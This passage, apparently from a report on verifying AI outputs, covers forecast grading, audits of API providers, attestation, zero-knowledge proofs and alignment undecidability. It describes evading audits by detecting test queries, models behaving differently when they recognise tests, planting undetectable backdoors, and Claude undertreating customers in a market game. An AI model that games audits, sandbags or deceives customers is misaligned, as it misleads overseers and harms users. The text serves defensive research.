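| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, covers a spring tournament with 99 shared questions. The Pros did better on 64% of them, but many of the bots' wins were larger. As individuals the Pros were still ahead, and in a later Metaculus analysis, nine of the ten outscored every bot.

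On 5 September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours. Anyone can enter the cup, so its human entrants were not necessarily the best forecasters. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written before the cup ended, a forecaster who works with an AI company compared such results to exhibition matches.

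These results suggest that the best AI systems are close to the best people on questions that resolve within a few months. They are much weaker evidence about longer-range forecasts, because few of those have resolved.

### Why advice is harder to grade than a forecast

A forecast of an 80% chance of rain tomorrow can be checked against tomorrow's weather. Judging advice requires comparing what happened with something that didn't, such as the phone calls a clinic manager could have made instead of sending texts.

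Medicine has a well-studied case of advice that seemed good to the doctors who followed it but led to more deaths. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with extra, irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so many prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose irregular beats had already responded to treatment. Researchers randomly assigned them to continue the drug or switch to a placebo, an inactive pill. In 1991 Debra Echt and colleagues reported that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either of two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos.

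If a doctor had prescribed one of these drugs to 50 such patients, about four would have died on average, instead of two. But four or more deaths among 50 untreated patients would happen about one time in ten, so he would have had little reason to suspect the drug. More than 90% of his patients would have survived, and their heartbeats would have looked better.

Random assignment solved the problem because the placebo group showed what would have happened otherwise. The clinic manager could do the same by texting a random half of her patients two days before their appointments and the rest on the morning of the appointment. If the true rates of missed appointments were 9% and 12%, she would need about 830 patients in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors. The trial would compare only these two methods, and a third might be better than both.

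Studying records of many similar cases is cheaper than running an experiment, but people who follow advice often differ in other ways from those who don't. In the Coronary Drug Project, another American heart trial, about 15% of the men who took their placebo pills regularly died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who didn't. The pills did nothing, so the regular takers must have differed in other ways, perhaps in their health or habits. Comparing clinics that followed an AI's advice with clinics that didn't could mislead in the same way.

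Early indicators can be measured sooner than final outcomes, but the heart drugs improved the indicator and still killed patients. An indicator is safer to rely on if treatments that improved it in earlier trials also improved the final outcome.

An adviser can also include predictions in the advice. For example, the AI could tell the manager that if she sends the texts, there is an 80% chance that fewer than 10% of patients will miss appointments over the next three months. She could then check this against her booking records. Checking many such predictions would show whether the AI's probabilities are reliable, but not whether it recommended the best option. To compare options, the AI would also have to forecast what would happen without the texts, and she can check only one of the two forecasts.

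Conditional forecasts can be accurate and still give bad guidance. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of an election. A forecaster may correctly expect a weak economy if the opposition wins, because a weak economy leads voters to choose the opposition. That doesn't mean the opposition would harm the economy. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

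The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study forecasts about causes. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, so they see both outcomes. This work will show whether AI systems can tell a cause from a coincidence in a game, where the rules are much simpler than in a clinic or an economy.

### Grades that arrive after the model has gone

AI companies replace their models within months, so a late grade may apply to a system that nobody uses any more. Some ForecastBench questions are about outcomes up to ten years ahead. A new entry appears on the main ranking only after 50 days, when most of its long-range forecasts are still unresolved.

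Grading people's forecasts can take as long. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall. In the coin-toss example, 38 questions would give a standard error of 0.016, which is larger than the gap between the two forecasters.

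A late grade is still useful to a company that uses it to train its next model. It also helps buyers if the company's forecasting methods stay similar from one model to the next. But the grade is less informative about a new model that differs a lot from the old one, and the prospect of repeat purchases gives a seller only a weak incentive to maintain quality when the results take years to appear.

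Researchers can shorten the wait for an outcome by scoring a forecast against a later crowd forecast. ForecastBench's original design did this for market questions that hadn't resolved. The later crowd forecast is also an early indicator, and scoring against it favours a model that predicts what the crowd will think, even where the crowd is wrong.

Another proposal, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), is to train a capable model only on old data and then ask it about later events. If a model were trained on nothing written after 2000, its forecasts for 2020 could be graded today. Its developers would have to keep every later document out of the training data, and people who already know what happened would be choosing the questions.

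Some people who work on AI oversight argue that much of what seems hard to check now will be easier to check later. A strategy memo that nobody can evaluate today may be easy to evaluate in six months, when its predictions have come true or failed. An AI assistant could ask the user to report back in six weeks, and its developer could learn from the replies.

The argument holds for forecasts and for programs that eventually work or break. It is weaker for the memo. A memo may contain only five or ten predictions, too few to tell good judgment from luck, and there is still nothing to compare its main recommendation with. Waiting for results also doesn't help someone who has to decide before they come in. Some questions, such as whether a philosophical argument is sound, may never be settled.

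### Checking forecasts against each other

Some mistakes in forecasts can be found before the outcome is known. Suppose an AI system gives a 60% chance that a law will pass and, when asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. The two must add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong. Changing both to 50% would improve their combined Brier score, where lower is better, whether or not the law passes. The original forecasts would score 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52, and the new ones would total 0.50.

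The change improves the score for the pair as a whole, but if the law passes, it worsens the score on the first question from 0.16 to 0.25. A forecaster can therefore become more consistent but less accurate on the questions people care about.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, looked for a way to improve both accuracy and logical consistency. They started with a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 and checked its probabilities against three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and so must those of a full set of mutually exclusive outcomes. A candidate also can't be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%. They then trained a small model to read the forecaster's reasoning on each group of related questions and revise the probabilities together.

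| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | 9.3% better | 82–90% less |
| Mathematical adjustment to the nearest consistent forecasts | 2.8% better | None left |
| Language model without the extra training | 4.0% worse | None left |

The last method made the forecasts perfectly consistent but less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its gain in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from the evidence behind the forecasts.

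Consistency checks work like the software tests that compare a program's outputs with each other. An inconsistency proves that something is wrong, but a forecaster can be consistent and wrong about everything. The clinic manager could check advice in a similar way by asking the AI to choose between texts and phone calls, then asking again with the options reversed. If the recommendation changes, she has a reason to distrust it, but an unchanged recommendation could still be wrong.

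## Tamper-evident records, attestation and verifiable computation

Grading forecasts requires a complete record, and whoever keeps the record may want to change it. Shopkeepers had the same problem with their staff. James Ritty, a saloon owner in Dayton, Ohio, suspected his bartenders of pocketing customers' money, so in 1879 he and his brother John patented an early cash register. The bartender pressed keys for the price, a dial showed the amount to everyone at the bar, and the machine added up the day's sales. Ritty could then compare the total with the cash.

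A bartender who entered too small an amount now had to do it in front of the customer. He could still leave out a sale, so later registers rang a bell and printed receipts, and customers came to expect an entry. The register did not record the quality of the whisky.

Medicine packaging has the same limit. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that somebody had laced with cyanide, probably after the bottles reached the shops. The FDA soon required most non-prescription medicines to have packaging that shows if it has been opened. The label must also describe the seal, because a buyer who doesn't expect a seal won't notice if it is missing. An intact seal is good evidence that nobody has opened the bottle since it left the factory, but not that the factory filled it correctly.

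### Hash chains and Merkle trees

An edit to a digital record leaves no visible mark unless somebody adds a way to detect it. A hash function provides one by turning a file of any length into a short code, 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

In a hash-chained log, each hash covers a new entry and the hash before it:

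*hₙ = hash(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)*.

Suppose an AI provider keeps such a log of its answers to the clinic manager, and she saves the hash of entry 1,000. If the provider later edits entry 500, every hash from there on changes, and the hash of entry 1,000 no longer matches her copy. If nobody outside the company saved a hash, the provider can recalculate the whole chain without anyone noticing. A chain is also slow to check, because to confirm that entry 500 is in the log, she has to recalculate the hashes of the 500 entries after it.

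In 1979 Ralph Merkle described a faster structure, now called a Merkle tree. In a log with eight entries, A to H, the software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs to get AB, CD, EF and GH. It combines those to get ABCD and EFGH, then combines these two into a single hash called the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes D, AB and EFGH. The reader hashes C herself and combines the result with D, then with AB, then with EFGH. If she ends up with the root she saved, C is in the log.

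Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. For a log with 2²⁰ entries, about a million, the proof has 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

Certificate Transparency uses these trees to monitor the companies that certify websites. Browsers use the certificates these companies issue to check that they have reached the real site. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certifier, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which were used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates. Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that lack signed receipts from such logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. In 2015 Google found one for its own address, issued by a subsidiary of the security company Symantec.

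The logs don't stop a certifier from issuing a false certificate, but they make it likely that somebody will notice. A dishonest log operator could show browsers one version of the log and website owners another, so readers have to compare roots with each other. Chrome's rule also discourages leaving certificates out of the logs, because a certificate without a receipt is useless to an attacker. Most AI answers aren't subject to a similar rule, so an AI company could leave embarrassing answers out of its published log, and the remaining entries would still pass every check.

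### What an AI customer cannot see

Many businesses use AI models through an API, a connection that sends their requests to a provider's computers and returns the answers. Providers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. The customer sees only the text and the bill, so a dishonest provider can cheat in the same three ways as a dishonest mechanic.

Secretly using a cheaper model is a form of undertreatment. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that sells access to a model with 405 billion parameters but runs one with 70 billion. A provider could also run a compressed copy of the advertised model, with its numbers rounded to save memory.

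*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider can overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model produced, without changing the text. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider bills for four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". Requiring the provider to publish each token's probability would make unlikely splits look suspicious, so Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a program that looks for longer splits that still seem plausible. With a small Llama model set to give unusually varied answers, the program added up to 11.2% to the bill. Under a stricter test of plausibility, the gain fell to 0.28%.

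This shows what a provider could do, not that any provider does it. But competition could make the problem worse, because a provider that inflates its counts by 11% can advertise a price 10% below an honest rival's and collect the same revenue.

Artola Velasco and colleagues recommend charging by the character, because customers can count characters themselves. They found that a provider could keep its average profit margin by basing the price per character on its usual ratio of tokens to characters, though it would lose money on some answers, particularly those not in English. This would not stop a provider from making its answers longer.

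Customers also cannot count text that they never see. Providers commonly show only a summary of a model's reasoning trace but charge for all of it. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), says that reasoning tokens are not visible through the API but are still billed as output.

*CoIn* (2025) proposes that the provider build a hash tree over its hidden tokens so that an outside auditor can check samples of them. In experiments, it detected inflated token counts up to 94.7% of the time. Other audits estimate how long the reasoning should have been. *Token Inflation* (2026) criticises such methods because the provider often supplies or influences the auditor's evidence.

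The last kind of cheating, overtreatment, is the hardest to catch. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes a provider that secretly adds an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can". The model produces the extra tokens, so the count is accurate, but the customer pays for work she didn't need.

### Identifying a model by its answers

Models differ in word choice, so an auditor can compare answers statistically to guess which model wrote them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied resellers that claim to offer well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. It found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and tested three of them on eight models each.

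A fingerprinting tool, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models, identified a different model from the one advertised in 11 of the 24 cases (46%). One reseller's GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. A customer who tested only one set of hard science questions would have missed the swap, because the two models score almost the same on it (45% and 43%), though they score 14% and 3% on competition mathematics.

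On six services that the researchers set up, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Correcting for those rates hardly changes the 46%. However, four of the 11 mismatches looked like a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money would have little reason to do that, so the tool may make more mistakes on real services than in the controlled test.

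A match doesn't guarantee good answers either. The tool correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model got only about 37% of medical exam questions right there, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

Catching a provider that swaps the model on only some requests is harder. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), who work at TokenRhythm Technologies, propose a test in *API-TAIL* for models that anyone can download. The auditor sends 200 ordinary requests and uses her own copy of the model to calculate how improbable each answer is. Honest providers use different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less probable, so the test first adjusts for any shift shared by the whole batch. It then counts the answers that are still improbable and raises an alarm if there are too many.

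An audit cost less than $0.16 in API fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. None of 26 honest services triggered an alarm in more than 7% of simulated audits. The table lists three cheaper or older models and shows how often the test detected a provider that used each one in place of Qwen3.8-27B for 10% of its answers.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
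| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version | 33% | 69% |

The last row comes from one provider's copy of the previous version. When Mei and colleagues took long answers from the developer's own copy, the test detected that copy at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of all answers. The test also raised false alarms in 79% to 99% of audits of a provider that openly added its own instructions to every request.

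*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that a provider could evade an audit by detecting specially constructed questions and sending only those to the real model, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions only during them. Audits that use ordinary-looking requests are harder to evade in this way.

### Running the computation again

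The most direct check is to repeat the work. An auditor with the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, feeds it the same request and compares the results. The results often differ even when the provider is honest. Graphics chips round after each addition and may add numbers in a different order each time, so the totals can differ slightly. A tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it.

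The auditor can avoid this by running the recorded answer through the model once and checking whether the internal numbers nearly match those from the original run. In *TOPLOC* (2025), Jack Min Ong and colleagues had the provider save a digest of those numbers as it generated the answer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The check detected every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision that they tried, with no false alarms. It was also much faster than generating the answer, because the model can process a finished text all at once.

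An auditor can check a random sample of requests instead of repeating them all. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model on 10% of requests, and each check shows conclusively whether it did, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. The provider must commit to its digests before it learns which requests the auditor will choose.

With this method, the customer has to trust whoever repeats the work. If the model's weights are secret, that is either the company itself or an auditor to whom it gives access. The auditor also has to see the customer's request, which some customers, such as a clinic, might not allow.

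### Hardware that signs what it has loaded

Attestation is signed evidence of which software or model produced an output, and on what machine. It relies on a processor with a secret signing key that the manufacturer installs and vouches for. The process has four steps:

1. When the machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads. This hash is called a measurement. The software then hashes the model's weights.
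2. The processor runs the software in encrypted memory that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change.
3. The customer's computer sends a random number, and the processor signs a report that contains the number and the hashes. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.
4. The customer's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the published ones. Only then does it send the request, encrypted so that only that machine can read it.

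Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024 to handle AI requests too large for a phone, combines this method with a public log. Apple promised that its devices would send data only to servers whose measured software appears in the log, so that Apple could not secretly run a different version for one customer.

The computing overhead is small. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues at Phala, a company that sells this kind of service, measured it on Nvidia's H100 chip. Typical requests to language models ran less than 7% slower, and the largest model they tested had almost no slowdown.

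The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the published software and the protection around the signing key. Researchers have repeatedly broken secure hardware from the major manufacturers, and in some cases obtained keys that would let them sign false reports. Some attacks require physical access to the machine, but the provider being checked may own it. Attestation therefore makes cheating harder, but it protects better against a careless employee than against a determined provider.

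Cameras and editing programs can sign files in a similar way. Under a standard called C2PA, backed by Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC among others, a camera signs a hash of each photograph, and editing software adds a signed list of changes. A missing signature proves little, because many websites remove it from uploaded pictures. Cameras can also sign images they shouldn't, and in 2025 Nikon revoked its signing certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to do so. Even a valid signature can't rule out that the photographer staged the scene.

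### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A provider can also prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model's weights or relying on special hardware. It first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. Software then rewrites the model's calculation as a very large set of equations in whole numbers, which requires rounding the weights. The software builds a proof that some set of weights matches the commitment and satisfies all the equations, and the customer's computer checks that proof.

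Checking can be much quicker than redoing the calculation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that *A* times *B* equals *C*, where each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Recalculating *C* in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a shortcut, which is to pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, *r*, and test whether

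*A(Br) = Cr*.

This takes only three million multiplications, and if *C* is wrong anywhere, a random *r* drawn from a large range will almost certainly reveal the error. Zero-knowledge proofs use related random checks and also hide the numbers.

The provider does most of the computation. In *zkLLM* (2024), Haochen Sun and colleagues proved one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes on a graphics processor. The proof was under 200 kilobytes. The run alone would take about a second, so proving it took very roughly a thousand times as long. In 2025, a system called zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. If zkLLM's proving time grew in proportion to model size, a run of a model that used a trillion parameters at once would take about 19 hours to prove. Such proofs are therefore practical for small models and occasional spot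 checks, but not for everyday use of the largest models.

A customer who accepts such a proof trusts the underlying cryptography and the software that wrote the equations, and that software can contain errors, as a specification can. She also needs someone to confirm that the committed weights are the ones independent evaluators tested. Otherwise, the proof shows only that the provider used the same weights each time, and those might be the cheap model's.

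### Verified treatment and honest markets

A mechanic who returns the old part can show that he replaced it, but not that it needed replacing. Similarly, a proof that the advertised model wrote the clinic manager's answer doesn't show that the answer is right. The proof might still help if providers behave better when they can't hide what they did. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested that idea in an online market game.

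About 600 Americans played in groups of four experts and four customers. Each customer had either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and only the expert could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the expert 2 units and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer. Experts set their prices first, and each customer then either chose an expert or stayed out and received 1.6.

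Everyone played under three sets of rules. With no restrictions, an expert could give either treatment and charge either price. When treatment was verifiable, he could charge only for the treatment he gave. Under liability, he had to solve the problem but could still overcharge.

In theory, it is enough that customers can verify which treatment they received, because they should choose an expert who earns the same from either treatment and so has no reason to recommend the wrong one. If the cheap treatment costs 2 to provide and the expensive one costs 6, an expert who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 either way, while a rival who charges 4 and 7 earns more from the cheap one.

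Erlei also ran the game with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the expert and instructed it to earn as much as possible. The table shows efficiency, the group's income as a share of the most it could have earned.

| Expert | No rules | Verifiable treatment | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Claude, given only the instructions | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| Claude, also given data from the human game | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.83 |

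The small gain from verifiable treatment in the human markets was not statistically significant. About 65% of customers visited an expert whether or not treatment was verifiable, compared with about 80% under liability. Most human experts were already honest, so verification had less overcharging to prevent.

When treatment was verifiable, Claude always gave the cheap treatment, which left every big problem unsolved. With the data from the human game, it set prices that gave it no reason to cheat and attracted more customers, but it still undertreated them. The customers would have seen which treatment they had paid for.

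A further version of the experiment was more encouraging for attestation. Human experts could hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective, such as maximising their own income or the total income of expert and customer. With no other rules, efficiency was 0.74 when customers could see the chosen objective and 0.52 when they couldn't. Customers could believe the disclosure because the researcher made it. Erlei warns that, without some means of enforcement, experts making their own disclosures could claim any objective. Attestation could in principle provide that enforcement by proving which instructions an AI adviser had received, but the experiment didn't test this.

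The game was much simpler than a real market. Players met once, so nobody could build a reputation. Experts diagnosed every problem perfectly, and liability worked every time. The stakes were small, and about 60% of the people who started failed a comprehension test or dropped out. The AI model dates from 2024.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated the same market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing both the customers and the experts. In single rounds, liability brought every customer into the market whatever objective the experts had. Over 16 rounds, verifiable treatment had no consistent benefit and sometimes lowered total income. Customers went to experts with low prices and did not check whether those prices gave the expert a reason to cheat. Erlei and Meub did not test liability over repeated rounds.

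Liability worked in these games because the rules forced every expert to solve the customer's problem. Erlei and Meub note that liability is often hard to enforce outside a game because fraud and negligence are hard to prove. A clinic could probably prove that a reminder script skips patients, but it would struggle to claim damages for advice that helped a little when other advice might have helped more.

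## Qualities of an output that no test, audit or later observation reveals

Spending more on tests wouldn't help the clinic manager prove that other advice would have worked better, because nobody observed what it would have achieved. Other qualities are hard to test for different reasons. For example, people may disagree about what counts as good, or a buyer may be unable to inspect a product without getting it for free. How much the manager can still check depends on which reason applies.

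### No agreed scale

Suppose she asks an AI system whether it would be fair to charge patients $20 for a missed appointment, and it answers yes. She can find out whether such fees reduce missed appointments, but she can't measure fairness, because people who agree on every fact about the fee may still disagree about charging a patient whose bus broke down. Officials gave "fresh" a scale by settling one label dispute after another. A medical association could similarly adopt a code on fees, and anyone could then check whether the advice complies with it. But compliance wouldn't convince a patient who thinks the code itself is unfair.

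She can check the factual claims behind the answer, such as who would end up paying the fee, against the clinic's records, but that helps only if the disagreement is partly about facts. She can also test the AI on cases that nearly everyone judges alike, such as whether a doctor may secretly sell patients' records. Wrong answers would show that it is a bad adviser, but even if it gets these cases right, she still has to assume that its judgment is as good on disputed questions.

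### No view of the alternative

In the model by Chiu and Karni, a customer can refuse to pay if a repair doesn't solve her problem. Suppliers still cheat, because unnecessary work solves it too and she can't tell that it was unnecessary. (Patients who took worthless tonics and recovered were in the same position.)

After a surgeon removes an appendix, a pathologist can examine it. A healthy appendix means that the operation was a mistake, but an inflamed one doesn't prove that it was necessary. In a Finnish trial that Paulina Salminen and colleagues published in 2015, doctors gave some patients with uncomplicated appendicitis antibiotics instead of surgery. Of the 256 such patients they followed for a year, 186 (73%) had no operation in that time. A similar patient who had surgery would therefore have had roughly a 73% chance of avoiding it for a year if she had taken antibiotics instead,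 but neither she nor her surgeon can find out whether she would have avoided it.

The trial gives a patient her odds if her case resembles the ones in it. Hospitals can also count how many of the appendixes each surgeon removes were healthy. A high share suggests that he operates too readily. But a surgeon can lower his share by waiting until he is certain, and some appendixes will burst in the meantime.

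The clinic manager can test an AI adviser on past decisions for which a trial has since identified the better option. She would have to use trials that the model didn't see in training, and assume that the past decisions are similar to the ones she faces.

### An outcome that comes too late, or only once

An engineer may certify that a dam's spillway, the channel that releases excess water, can handle a flood that comes once in 10,000 years on average. The chance of such a flood in the dam's first century is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. A dam whose spillway is too small will therefore probably stand for a hundred years too, so survival is almost no evidence for the engineer's claim.

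Other engineers can check parts of the claim now. They can crush samples of the concrete, test a scale model of the spillway and estimate the size of the flood from rainfall records. Relying on these checks assumes that they cover every way the dam could fail. A spillway of the right size doesn't help if water seeps through the foundation and erodes the dam from inside, as happened at Idaho's Teton Dam in 1976. The engineers can also look at how the designer's other dams held up in ordinary floods, but this assumes that a dam's performance in common floods predicts its performance in rare ones.

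### What an answer leaves out

A reader can check every claim in an answer and still not learn what is missing from it, such as a contrary study. Training an AI model on readers' ratings can make this problem worse, as shown by a small numerical example in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026).

Suppose the clinic manager sees a 10% chance that a new booking program will fail within a year. Her AI adviser has read that other clinics complained about the program, which would raise her estimate to 40%, and that the maker fixed some of the faults, which would then lower it to 20%. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's formula for how much a reader thinks her forecast has improved gives 0.31 for the complaints alone and 0.04 for the two facts together. If the manager rates the answer by how useful it seems, she rewards the adviser for leaving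 out the repairs.

Their remedy is to offer her more information about the first piece before she decides what it is worth. A rival adviser can then profit by mentioning the repairs, if one has heard of them. They say their version for training AI models is still imperfect.

A reviewer can sometimes estimate how many trials a search missed. Suppose two researchers search separately for trials of appointment reminders. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second researcher found half of the first one's trials, so he probably found about half of all the trials, which puts the total near 30. Together they found 25, so they missed about five. Biologists count fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate of missing trials assumes that the searches are independent. If both researchers used the same database,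 their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low.

A lack of effort can also go unnoticed, because a report that no contrary trials exist looks the same whether the search took ten hours or ten minutes. The manager can test for this by adding a topic on which she already knows of ten trials and counting how many the AI finds. But this test works only if the AI doesn't recognise the planted topic and try harder on it, which is doubtful for models that can recognise tests.

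### A check that costs as much as the work

Suppose an AI system copies 10,000 handwritten patient records into a database. Checking a record means rereading the handwriting, which takes nearly as long as typing the record. If a clerk checks 300 records at random and finds no mistakes, probably fewer than 1% of all the records are wrong, but that could still be nearly 100 records.

Checking a sample is good enough for a mailing list, but not if one of the errors is in the dose of a blood thinner. Relying on a sample means assuming that the harm depends on how many errors there are, not on the worst one. A clerk who knows which entries are dangerous can check every dose and only a sample of the addresses.

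### When inspection gives the product away

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't judge what a piece of information is worth until she has it, and by then she has no reason to pay. Suppose a consultant asks the manager for $500 to explain why her patients miss appointments. She can keep the $500 if he tells her first, but if she pays first, she may hear something she already knew.

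Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh build on a proposal by Weiss and colleagues called the Information Bazaar. The buyer sends an AI agent to read the information and decide whether to buy it. If the agent declines, it must not bring back what it read. The buyer has to assume the agent judges as she would, and the seller has to assume it forgets what it read.

Forgetting can also lead to a worse decision. In one of their examples, a buyer has to choose between raw beans, boiled beans and rice. The boiled beans are best, the rice is unhealthy and the raw beans are toxic. While choosing which other facts to buy, her agent learns that boiling removes the toxin. If it has forgotten this when it chooses the meal, its safest choice is rice. Their own protocol therefore lets the agent keep everything it has bought until the final decision.

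For some mathematical problems, a seller can use a zero-knowledge proof to show he has the solution without revealing it. Researchers are still trying to extend this to informal questions. The manager could also ask the consultant about another clinic whose records she has already studied, and assume he would do as well with her own clinic's.

### What mathematicians have ruled out

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

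*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) sketches why there can't be a perfect checker that reads any AI system's code and decides whether the system will ever give a bad answer. If there were one, an opponent could build a system that runs the checker on its own code, then gives a bad answer if the checker approves it and behaves well if the checker rejects it. The checker would be wrong about that system in either case.

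*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that nobody can decide whether a sufficiently general AI system is aligned, meaning that it does what people intend. It also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that a system might be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Both points hold for a method that must handle every system, which a developer doesn't need. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out settling the question for a particular program, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out. A developer can refuse to release any system that she can't prove safe, though this means rejecting some safe ones. For example, the programmers of seL4 and CompCert wrote their code so that they could prove things about it.

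The theorem also doesn't apply to a model that reads inputs of limited length and always stops, because a tester could in principle try every input. Melo and colleagues note that this is hopeless in practice, since inputs of 300 bits, about 37 characters, have 2³⁰⁰ possible values, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a judge to the system to replace any bad answer with a harmless one. But someone would still have to write a program that recognises bad answers, which is difficult when people have no agreed scale for judging them.

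In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a company hired to train a bank's loan-approval model could plant a backdoor, a secret way to get any loan approved by slightly changing the application. Testers who can only submit applications to the model and to a version without the backdoor can't find a single application on which the two differ. For certain simple kinds of model, testers can't detect the backdoor even if they can read every number in the model and all the training data.

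"Can't" here means that no test could do it in a feasible time. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Scientific American explains that online security rests on similar unproven assumptions. The proofs for testers who can read the model cover two simple training methods, not today's large language models. The proofs also don't imply that accidental flaws are undetectable.

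Saboteurs who control only the training data have less power. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studied attackers who teach a model a secret rule through labelled examples of when to misbehave. The backdoor works only if training can teach the model the rule, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. Kaneko's experiments on four language models fitted this prediction. But the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and may not be able to get them by inspecting the model.

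*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes disarm a backdoor without finding it. In a simple case, the right answer is always proportional to the input. To get the answer for *x*, the user picks a random number *r*, asks the model about *r* and about *x − r*, and adds the two answers. Each question looks random on its own, so a trigger hidden in *x* never reaches the model. This works only when the true answers follow a known pattern, and loan decisions don't follow one.

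### Whether checking is easier than producing

Many plans for overseeing AI depend on work being easier to check than to do. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) argues that buyers without expertise can't rely on this. His example is a comedy sketch in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. A client like that can't tell an expert from a confident fraud. She also can't tell when the work has failed, so she can't improve it by trial and error. He expects most people who want an AI to do alignment research for them to be in her position.

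In the comments, Jonathan Paulson replied that this argument proves too much, since Apple's Tim Cook couldn't do all the work of designing an iPhone. Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, listed products that were hard to build but easy to judge, including the moon landing and the mRNA vaccine against Covid. DirectedEvolution argued that a non-expert can outsource a job if somebody is able to do it and she can recognise success and offer a large enough reward.

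Wentworth mostly agreed, and DirectedEvolution agreed that nobody yet has a reliable way to recognise success in alignment. They still disagreed about whether a buyer could also outsource the search for a test. Wentworth thought the client in the sketch should draw some lines herself instead.

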